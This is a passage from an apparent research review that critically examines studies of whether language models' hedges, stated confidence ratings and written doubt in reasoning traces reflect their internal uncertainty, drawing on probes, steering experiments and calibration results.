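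If both shares are 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.56, close to the smaller models' results on TriviaQA. An observed correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true one of only 0.34, so random error of that size can't explain the weak results on NQ-Open.

A correlation can also be low because one of the measures hardly varies, as a study of numerical ratings shows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. They compared these ratings with log-probability confidence on eight classification tasks and with semantic entropy on two question-answering tasks.

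Across individual classification questions, the average correlation between stated confidence and log-probability confidence was only 0.135, partly because many models rated nearly every answer close to the top of the scale. Correlations were higher where the ratings varied more. Putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised the ratings but weakened their connection with log-probability confidence. A model's stated confidence can therefore respond to tone even when it also reflects some uncertainty.

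Hedging could be similar. The correlations on TriviaQA and NQ-Open make it unlikely that hedging is purely a matter of style. Hedging scores also differed between right and wrong answers, averaging 0.17 for right answers and 0.49 for wrong ones in Llama 3.1 8B. But this doesn't show that uncertainty causes the hedges. Models may hedge more on questions with unfamiliar names, for example, and those questions also tend to produce inconsistent answers.

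The correlations also compare two kinds of output, the wording of the answers and the spread of their meanings, so they don't directly test the hedging direction. A better test would measure each question's hidden state along that direction, without steering, and check whether the value tracks semantic entropy. If the model relies on the direction to match its hedges to the entropy, removing it should make the hedges stop tracking the entropy. Ji and colleagues report only how steering changed the average amount of hedging, which is evidence that the direction can control hedging but not that the model normally relies on it.

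### Steering hedges to match semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues used the direction to repair the mismatch. Their method steers an answer towards more hedging when its semantic entropy is high and its hedging score is low. The strength for a question $x$ is

$$\alpha(x) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{SE(x)}{\ln N} - VU(x),\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $VU$ is the hedging score, and the clip function keeps the result between 0 and a maximum set for each model. In the BSkyB example, the ten samples had a semantic entropy of 0.90. Dividing by $\ln 10$ gives 0.39, so with a hedging score of 0.05 the strength would be 0.34. The strength is never negative, so the method can add doubt but not remove it.

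The researchers steered only answers that a separate detector flagged as probably wrong. The detector was a logistic regression on semantic entropy and the hedging score. Adding the hedging score raised its AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA and from 0.712 to 0.757 on PopQA. Some of that gain may come simply from identifying abstentions, which have high hedging scores and which the researchers counted as non-errors.

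Averaged over the three datasets, the repair had these effects:

| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Right answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
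| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average in relative terms, but much of the improvement came from abstention. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points and all errors by 6.7, so about two thirds of the drop in confident errors came from wrong answers becoming abstentions and only one third from wrong answers gaining a hedge. The proportions were similar in Mistral, while hedging contributed more than half in Qwen and Llama 3.1 70B. The drawback was greatest for Mistral on PopQA, where abstentions rose from 15.4% to 43.6% and right answers fell from 26.4% to 23.9%.

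Some of the reduction in confident errors did not depend on the hedging direction. When the researchers steered flagged answers from Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors of the same strength, confident errors on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the hedging direction. The random vectors produced a little over a third of the hedging direction's improvement on NQ-Open and about 40% on PopQA. They barely changed the hedging scores of wrong answers, so they must have reduced confident errors in some other way, perhaps by disrupting the model enough to change its answer.

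In this repair, the researchers connect the model's uncertainty to its wording by computing the entropy and setting the strength, so the repair doesn't show that models make that connection themselves. In one variant, they replaced the ten samples with probes that predicted both semantic entropy and hedging from the last token of the question. Confident errors on NQ-Open fell from 40.2% to 28.5%, so the hidden states already contained much of the information the repair needed before the model began to answer. On TriviaQA, this variant reduced confident errors by only one percentage point. Miao and Ungar built a similar repair for numerical confidence.

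### Written doubt in reasoning traces

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe" in their intermediate steps. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that doubt affects a model's later steps only if the model writes it down. They reason that a model generates each token from the preceding text rather than from its internal states, so any unwritten doubt is "informationally inert".

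This overlooks attention, which makes information about doubt in the hidden states of earlier tokens available to later tokens, whether or not the model has written "wait". In the swap experiments on Gemma 3 27B, for example, replacing one hidden state changed the later confidence rating even though the text was identical. Kim and colleagues' account also requires internal doubt to have some effect, since otherwise it could not cause the model to write "wait".

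Their information-theoretic argument has a related problem. They suggest that internal doubt may contain information about the correct answer beyond what is in the text so far. But a transformer computes its hidden states from the text without randomness, so the text already determines the doubt. Writing the doubt down can help only by making it easier for the model to use.

There are two reasons to expect a written "wait" to help. First, it enters at the first layer, so every layer can use it. Attention at layer 25 reads earlier tokens' states as they enter that layer, so if doubt first appears in those states, the first 24 layers cannot use it when the model processes later tokens. Second, a written "wait" makes certain continuations more likely, such as checking the previous step.

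Kim and colleagues' experiments support the weaker claim that writing doubt down helps. They took failed solutions to mathematics problems from two base models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, cut them off partway through, and let the models continue, with or without a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" With the phrase, about 15% of the failed attempts recovered. Without it, almost none of the solutions cut at the 90% mark did. The researchers inserted the phrase only into solutions that were already wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often it might spoil correct ones. Because the researchers supplied the doubt, the result concerns the effect of the words, not whether a model's own hedges convey its uncertainty.

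In another experiment, they blocked nine words associated with doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning). Performance fell by around 10%, although the models sometimes expressed doubt in other words. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on 800 of their own correct solutions that contained no expressions of doubt. The strongest, with 32 billion parameters, solved 80.0% of 30 competition problems before this training and 43.3% after it. The training probably also discouraged the models from checking their work, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from losing the words themselves.

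Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, provide more direct evidence that internal doubt affects later text. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule for editing paragraphs. They then derived a direction in Qwen3 8B by contrasting the text after the rule is satisfied with the text before. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen3 8B's position along this direction dropped sharply just before it backtracked. Steering the model downwards along the direction made backtracking more common, and steering it upwards made backtracking rarer. Steering also changed whether the model expected a partial solution to succeed. The researchers steered every token, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of doubt at one earlier step, but it shows that an internal signal can influence whether the model questions its work.

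*U-Space* (2026) similarly steered separate directions for different kinds of uncertainty. Adding the ambiguity direction during reasoning made the model less confident in the targeted part of the text. The effect also spread to later tokens, but it could have spread through the altered text as well as through the hidden states.

Written doubt is not a reliable sign that a model has found an error or is still undecided. Kim and colleagues found that when reasoning models questioned an earlier step without any visible mistake, the line of reasoning they doubted was wrong in only 24.4% of cases on average. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identified the point at which three reasoning models settled on their answers, and found that "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers of deliberation both before and after it.

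Gani and colleagues compared decisiveness with internal confidence at each reasoning step in seven models. They estimated confidence from token probabilities, from a method that also uses hidden states, and from how consistently the model reproduced the step. Reasoning training did not by itself improve faithfulness, and prompts that helped ordinary chat models mostly did not help reasoning models. The three estimates often disagreed about the same text, so a model could appear faithful by one and unfaithful by another.

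Their results for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 show that wording is only part of the problem. The model solved 63.9% of a set of multi-step reasoning problems and 6.3% of Humanity's Last Exam, but its reasoning sounded about equally decisive on both (0.67 and 0.68). The first two confidence estimates were also about the same on both sets, and the consistency estimate was slightly higher on the exam. Matching the model's hedges more closely to any of these estimates would not have warned readers that it got nearly every exam question wrong.

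## The view that numerical confidence is separate from what the model knows

Miao and Ungar's claim about numerical confidence resembles Ji and colleagues' claim about hedges. Miao and Ungar argue that a model's hidden states contain a good estimate of how likely it is to be right, but that the confidence it states comes from a separate signal. They describe this as a failure to read out knowledge rather than a lack of it. If they are right, the model in the BSkyB example had the information behind the probe's 40% but did not use it when it stated 95%.

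### Three prompts and two probes

They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with three kinds of prompt. The first asked the model to solve a problem and did not mention confidence. The second asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it could solve the problem, but told it not to solve it. The third asked for a rating and then a solution. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

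The accuracy probe read the hidden state at the last token of the solve-only prompt and predicted how often the model solved the problem. At layer 21 of the base Qwen model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy after the researchers grouped questions of similar accuracy. Another probe predicted the number the model stated when asked only for its confidence. On held-out questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy (R²), and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

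The weight vectors of the accuracy and confidence probes had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar take this as evidence of separate signals, but probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still give correlated outputs. They therefore extracted ten directions for each quantity and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Removing the ten accuracy directions from the hidden states reduced the confidence probe's R² by at most 4%. Removing the ten confidence directions reduced the accuracy probe's R² by 4% to 28%, depending on the layer. The best-matched combinations of the two sets still had a correlation of up to 0.40, so the separation is strong but not complete.

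The accuracy probe may owe some of its success to the wording of the questions. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, also using activations from before the model answered. Their probes predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, which is related to accuracy but not the same. They also trained a classifier that used only the words of the question. On factual questions, the probe at the first layer where it worked did not beat this classifier in 9 of 11 tests. Later layers contained more information. On the easier MATH problems, the word classifier had an AUROC of 0.70 for the base 7B model, while the probe had 0.68 at an early layer and 0.83 at its best layer. Miao and Ungar's probe at layer 21 of the same model therefore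 probably detects more than wording, but a similar comparison would show how much more.

### Rating a question before answering it

The confidence prompt forbids solving the problem, so the model has no answer to evaluate when it gives its rating. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a rating given before answering, which estimates the probability that the model will solve the problem, from one given afterwards, which estimates the probability that a particular answer is right. If three of ten sampled answers to the BSkyB question give the correct year, 1998, a well-calibrated rating before answering is 30%. The rating should be close to zero after the model answers "1996" and close to 100% after it answers "1998".

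This difference matters because Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that most of the information behind Gemma's ratings appeared only after the answer. If other models also do most of their evaluation after answering, Miao and Ungar measured stated confidence before most of the relevant information was available. Their results would then show that a model's forecast about a question is separate from its accuracy, but not that its rating of an answer is also separate.

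Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared ratings before and after answering in two commercial models and five open-weight ones of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Ratings given afterwards were better calibrated and better at predicting correctness in nearly all settings, though mostly by modest amounts. But probes kept their advantage over the ratings. In the open-weight models, the best probe's AUROC exceeded that of the ratings by these amounts:

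| Questions | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mathematical | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Logical | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Letting the model answer first therefore does not close the gap between what a probe can read from the hidden states and what the model's numerical rating conveys. This supports the weaker half of Miao and Ungar's claim, but it does not show that the rating comes from a separate signal. The same gap would remain if the rating depended on the same information but conveyed it badly.

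Another difficulty is that the main probe results come from a base model, which has had no training in reporting on its own abilities. When Ghosh and colleagues offered the base version of Qwen2.5 7B five confidence labels, it used almost only "CERTAIN" and "NO_IDEA". The form of the question also matters in instruction-tuned models. Across all five models, ratings from 0 to 100, the five labels and a choice between answering and passing were at most weakly correlated with one another (−0.07 to 0.25). A direction fitted to one way of asking may therefore not work for another.

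### Solving and rating in one pass

Miao and Ungar also compared the two signals when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same output. For this comparison, they computed each direction as a difference between average hidden states instead of using probe weights. One direction separated high from low stated confidence, and the other separated high from low accuracy. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose from about zero in the early layers to +0.26 at layer 21. With the combined prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

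They call this the reasoning contamination effect. They hypothesize that a hard problem produces strong internal activity, which the part of the model that generates the rating treats as a sign of engagement rather than difficulty. Confidence would then rise on the problems that are hardest for the model.

The design does not support that reading. The combined prompt asks for the rating first, and the researchers read the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. Reasoning could not have contaminated the signal at that point unless the model solves the problem internally while reading it. The change from +0.26 to −0.63 could instead reflect the difference in position, since the confidence-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", where the model is about to output its rating, while the combined prompt ends with instructions on how to format the final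 answer. The comparison is also between the highest value at one layer and the lowest at another.

A second piece of evidence is that the model solved fewer problems when the researchers steered its stated confidence under the combined prompt, and stronger steering reduced the number further. They steered the tokens the model generated, which here included its solution, so a large vector could have disrupted the mathematics directly.

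Kale found that a model's ratings improve after it produces a solution, most of all in mathematics, which suggests that reasoning usually helps a model rate itself. Because those ratings came after the solution, the finding doesn't show what happens when a model rates first and solves second.

### Steering the stated number

To test whether the confidence direction affects the rating, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the confidence-only prompt. Ten included a note about how confident the model should be. One note told the model to assume it was probably wrong unless the problem was trivially simple, and another told it not to underestimate itself. For each question, they took the average hidden state in runs with a rating above 75% and subtracted the average in runs with a rating below 25%. They averaged these differences over questions and added multiples of the result to the model's hidden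 state while it generated its rating.

The table gives the average rating in per cent. A strength of 0.75 means the added vector was three quarters as long as a typical hidden state.

| Model | Questions | −0.75 | −0.25 | No steering | +0.25 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 23.1 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 34.5 | 42.8 | 56.2 | 67.1 | 94.5 |
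| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 18.2 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 17.8 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 56.5 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 29.3 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 45.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 67.8 |

Adding the vector and subtracting it both moved the ratings as expected, so the direction can control them. But the vectors were far longer than those used by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, which were at most 15% as long as the hidden state.

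The way the researchers built the vector also limits what it can say about separation. Suppose that the hidden state is roughly the sum of a part $u_q$ that depends on the question and a part $n_k$ that depends on the note:

$$h_{q,k} \approx u_q + n_k$$

Subtracting two states for the same question cancels $u_q$ and leaves a difference between notes. This controls well for topic and difficulty, as Miao and Ungar intended. But any information about whether the model can solve the problem is in $u_q$, so the subtraction removes that too. The resulting vector may mainly encode whether the prompt told the model to be cautious. Steering along it would then reproduce the effect of that instruction without changing any evaluation the model makes.

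A vector built from MATH problems also shifted ratings on the other three sets. In Llama, it moved the average rating on TriviaQA from 24.2% to 6.0% in one direction and to 76.5% in the other. In Qwen, the average ranged only from 52.7% to 64.3%. The unsteered averages differ from those in the first experiment, where Llama's average on TriviaQA was 48.1%. Since no vector is added at strength zero, these averages should be about the same in both experiments, so something else must have changed, such as the prompts or the sample of questions.

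Steering vectors from the base models also changed the confidence stated by the instruction-tuned versions. Llama's average rating was 87.8% without steering, and steering moved it as low as 11.4% and as high as 95.8%. Miao and Ungar suggest that instruction tuning leaves the confidence signal in place and that overconfidence comes from a failure to read it out. But the vector they transferred controls the stated number. To show that the model still has an accurate signal, they would need to transfer the accuracy probe.

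### Setting the number from the probe

Miao and Ungar used both directions to correct the ratings. They used the accuracy probe to estimate how likely the model was to solve a problem, then adjusted this estimate with a rescaling step fitted on held-out questions. To choose a steering strength that should make the model state the adjusted estimate, they measured the average rating at strengths from −2 to 2 on validation questions and inverted the resulting curve.

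For example, suppose that the probe gives a MATH problem a 40% chance of success. In the table above, Qwen's average rating is 48.6% at a strength of −0.25 and 35.7% at −0.5, so linear interpolation gives a strength of about −0.42. A problem with a higher estimate would get a weaker downward push, or an upward one.

They tested this on MATH, averaging 50 generated ratings for each problem. The comparison method, SteerConf, combines ratings from prompts that range from cautious to confident. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

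| Model | Ordinary ratings | SteerConf | Probe and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the figures give a factor of 3.4 for Qwen and 10.6 for Mistral. The average distance between a problem's rating and the model's accuracy on it also fell, from 36.9 to 11.8 points in Qwen. The corrected ratings therefore followed differences between problems rather than just shifting down together.

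This improvement comes from the probe, which supplies the number that steering makes the model state. Printing the probe's estimate next to the answer might have worked as well or better, but Miao and Ungar do not include that comparison. Their results also use the average of 50 ratings, whereas a user would see only one. The repaired rating is still a forecast about the problem, so it would be the same whether the model's solution turned out right or wrong.

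### Locating the components that raise ratings

Zhao and colleagues let the model answer before rating its confidence, which avoids the main objection to Miao and Ungar's design. They studied two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on PopQA, MMLU and NQ-Open to find the attention heads and MLPs that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers.

To measure how strongly the model leans towards high numbers, they took six high ratings, $H = \{70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99\}$, and six low ones, $L = \{0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30\}$, and computed

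$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of rating $c$ at the end of the prompt. They then replaced the model's wrong answer with the true one and measured the change in $D$, which had a correlation of 0.82 with the change in the rating itself in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

Seeing the true answer in place of its own sometimes made the model more confident and sometimes much less confident. The researchers kept only the cases where the true answer sharply lowered $D$. In these cases, the model was confident in its own wrong answer and doubtful about the right one.

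On these cases, they scored every connection between components. For a connection from component $a$ to component $b$, the score is

$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4} \left.\frac{\partial D}{\partial\, \text{input}_b}\right|_{x_k} \cdot \left(\text{out}_a^{\text{own}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{true}}\right)$$

The score of the connection from $a$ to $b$ is the product of two factors. The first is how sensitive $D$ is to the input of $b$, averaged over five points between the prompt with the model's own answer and the prompt with the true answer. The second is how much $a$'s output differs between those two prompts. If the output changes by 2 units and each unit raises $D$ by 0.3, the connection scores 0.6. A component's score is the sum of its connections' scores.

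High scores were concentrated in the middle and late layers. Nearly all of Qwen's top ten components were MLPs in layers 24 to 35, while Llama's included two attention heads, in layers 13 and 14. Eight of Qwen's top ten on PopQA also ranked in the top ten on both other datasets. To check the scores, the researchers cut connections directly. Keeping only the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the difference between the two prompts. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's lean towards high ratings.

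### Calibration after intervening on the top ten

The researchers then changed the output of the top ten components at the end of the rating prompt, across each full dataset. In mean ablation, they replaced each output with its average over prompts that contained the true answer. In steering, they subtracted a fraction of the average difference between own-answer and true-answer prompts. The last column of the table shows Platt scaling, which they reported for four of the six cases. It uses a two-parameter curve to convert the stated rating into a probability without changing the model.

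| Model and dataset | Calibration error before | Mean ablation | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
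| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |

Platt scaling did better in all four cases, even though the steering column uses the best strength for each dataset. Zhao and colleagues say that they do not aim to beat such methods and offer the improvement as causal evidence that these components inflate the ratings. It is good evidence that the components can lower or raise ratings in general. Whether the ratings became more informative is another matter, and the Brier score can help to answer it. This is the mean squared difference between each rating $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When all answers in a bin have the same rating, it splits into three parts:

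$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2 = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})$$

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration error. Resolution measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, and the last term depends only on the model's accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues used this split to show that stated confidence can have a low calibration error while doing little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In their tests, stated confidence clustered near the average accuracy after rescaling, and it had half the resolution of confidence measured by agreement between samples.

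Something similar happened with Llama on PopQA. Increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the answers did not change, the ratings almost certainly became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mean ablation, which had the lowest calibration error, also gave a Brier score of 0.161. The best calibration thus came from pushing the ratings towards a similar low value for every answer.

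### Confidence in the model's own answer

Zhao and colleagues call the components insensitive to correctness because of a control experiment on Qwen. They replaced the model's wrong answer with each of four alternatives and repeated the search. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Change in $D$ | Top-ten components in common with the original search |
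|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another wording of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

All four replacements lowered the model's lean towards high ratings by about the same amount. The researchers conclude that the components raise confidence in the model's answer whether or not it is right. They also searched for the components that retrieve the factual answer, and only three of the top ten were the same as those for confidence.

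*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in behaviour. Some wrong answers received confidence close to zero when the user supplied them, but up to 60% when they came from the model.

However, components that are insensitive to correctness could still be sensitive to the model's internal uncertainty. The model gave "architect" because it assigned that answer a high probability, and it presumably assigned lower probabilities to all four replacements. If it rated answers by these probabilities, it would also lower its rating for each replacement, including the true answer. The "board game" result fits this explanation least well, because that replacement lowered $D$ only slightly more than "priest" did, even though a board game is not an occupation. A more direct test would compare the model's own answers and check whether the components'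 outputs are weaker when its log-probability confidence is low.

The result also depended on which cases the researchers searched. When they searched cases where the true answer raised the model's confidence, they found a different set of components, none of them in the original top ten. They take this as a sign that the first set is specific to overconfidence. But it also means that other components raise ratings for true answers, at least in some cases, and that the conclusion about correctness applies only to the first set.

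These experiments also do not contradict the cached-retrieval account. Zhao and colleagues intervened at the end of the rating prompt, where the model converts its information into a number. The components they found could add a general bias towards high numbers to an evaluation the model stored at the post-answer position.

### Recognising an unsolvable problem and saying so

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos extend the separation from numerical confidence to verdicts about whether a mathematics problem has a solution. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which leave out necessary information or include a contradiction. One variant asks how many licence plates have two letters that are different but must also be the same, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170.

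Declining an unsolvable problem differs from declining for lack of knowledge, because the correct response is that no answer exists. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a problem is solvable and another to predict whether the model's response treats it as solvable, as judged by another model. They call these knowledge and verbalization. On the licence-plate problem, the first probe predicted that the problem was unsolvable, while the second predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

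| Model | Cosine similarity of the two directions | AUROC of the solvability probe | AUROC of the verdict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.255 | 0.655 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.349 | 0.728 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.380 | 0.814 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.473 | 0.790 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.504 | 0.872 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.609 | 0.851 | 0.929 |
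| Qwen3 30B | 0.647 | 0.824 | 0.850 |

The directions are distinct but far from perpendicular, so the separation is much weaker than Miao and Ungar report. The solvability probe is also trained to predict the true label, which is only a stand-in for what the model has worked out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC is 0.655, so it is unclear whether the model usually detects the problem.

The researchers found that when models invented an answer to an unsolvable problem instead of declining it, the verdict probe's output changed more than the solvability probe's. They infer that models invent answers mainly because they fail to express what they have recognised. But the difference between the probes largely follows from how they were trained. Among unsolvable problems, the verdict probe's training labels separate invented answers from declined ones, while the solvability label is the same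 for all of them.

Their prompting result is more informative. Telling the models that a problem was probably unsolvable changed only the verdict probe's classification in 27% to 55% of cases, and only the solvability probe's in 8% to 13%. The hint therefore affected what the models said more than it affected the solvability probe's reading. In the reasoning models, the solvability signal was present early in the reasoning and stayed about level, while the verdict signal grew stronger up to the final answer.

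Xiros and colleagues then steered along each direction and along their sum. Steering at every token at high strengths made Qwen3 4B decline 60% to 80% of solvable problems, compared with 1% without steering. To limit this, they steered only at tokens where the solvability probe's output exceeded 0.5. With this restriction, the combined direction worked best in Qwen3 4B and the solvability direction alone worked best in Qwen3 30B.

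This does not yet show that recognising unsolvability makes Qwen decline. The solvability and verdict directions have a cosine similarity of 0.647, so adding one unit along the solvability direction also moves the state 0.647 units along the verdict direction. Steering with only the component of the solvability direction perpendicular to the verdict direction would separate the two effects. The restriction also contributes to the effect, because it uses the probe to select where to intervene, much as Miao and Ungar's repair uses a probe to set the confidence number.

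In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering moved the hidden states along the intended directions but had no detectable effect on how often the models declined. This was true even of the verdict direction, so although the verdict probe could decode what these models would say, the direction it found did not control what they said.

### Larger models and ratings that vary more

Miao and Ungar tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. Small models often give nearly the same rating to every question, which is one reason to expect a difference. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. Zhang and colleagues also found weaker correlations with log-probability confidence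 where ratings varied less.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* shows that a small model can express doubt in words but usually not in numbers. Some of its test stories leave the answer open, as when a pencil could be in either of two boxes. In these cases, Qwen3 4B worded its answer as certain 14% of the time and failed to say "I don't know" 27% of the time, but it gave the top confidence rating 80% of the time. The model could evidently use the uncertainty in the story when it chose its words. However, the numerical test asked for a rating before the model gave any answer, as Miao and Ungar's did.

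Among commercial models, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger scale and more reasoning effort generally improved the calibration of stated confidence. It tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two of the models had better Brier scores than the human tester. The test measured only the models' outputs, so it cannot show whether the better-calibrated models draw more on an internal signal or have just learned to state more suitable numbers.

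Evidence from model internals on the effect of model size is mixed. Zhao and colleagues repeated their search on Qwen2.5 7B and found the same kind of components, and nine of the top ten were the same on PopQA and NQ-Open. Xiros and colleagues found that the two directions were more closely aligned in Qwen3 30B than in Qwen3 4B, but less closely aligned in Gemma 4 31B than in either.

Model size is also unlikely to explain why Miao and Ungar's results differ from those of Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, who found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B as in Gemma 3 27B. Miao and Ungar used a model of the same family and size as Qwen 2.5 7B but asked it to rate its confidence before it answered. The order of the two requests is therefore the more likely cause, which researchers could check by repeating Miao and Ungar's probes at the post-answer position.

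## The view that stated confidence tracks willingness to commit to an answer

Kumaran probed the hidden state at the post-answer position in Gemma 4 31B. It contained some information about whether the answer was right and much more about whether the model would later stand by it. He therefore takes a position between the cached-retrieval account and Miao and Ungar's. On his view, stated confidence comes from an internal evaluation of the answer, but that evaluation reflects the model's readiness to commit to the answer more than the chance that it is right. In the BSkyB example, "95%" would mean roughly that the model is prepared to give the user 1996 as its answer, and would be weaker evidence that 1996 is correct.

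### Answering first and deciding later

In the earlier abstention study, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues listed abstention as a fifth option next to four possible answers. Kumaran instead had the models answer first. A separate prompt then showed each model the question and its answer and asked for a confidence rating, either in ten categories or from 0 to 100. Another prompt showed the question and answer again and asked the model to output A to give the answer to the user or B to abstain. This prompt repeated the earlier study's warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. The decision therefore concerned one particular answer, and the model no longer divided probability between abstaining and the possible answers.

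Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro without reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

All four models abstained more often on their wrong answers than on their right ones, but the difference was sometimes small. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 abstained on 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen abstained on 40.5% of its wrong answers and 18.1% of its right ones.

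### The gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness

Kumaran measured how well each confidence signal predicted the model's decision and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference is the gap:

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For abstention, the AUROC is the chance that an answer the model stood by has a higher confidence than one it withheld. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's category ratings had an AUROC of 0.80 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, a gap of 0.26 (from unrounded values). Its log-probability confidence had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.66 respectively, a gap of −0.04.

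| Model and questions | Gap for category ratings | Gap for ratings from 0 to 100 | Gap for log-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
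| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The gap for stated confidence was nearly always positive, even when the warning was removed from the decision prompt. Kumaran describes the gap for log-probability confidence as close to zero, which is true on average but not for Gemma 3 or GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

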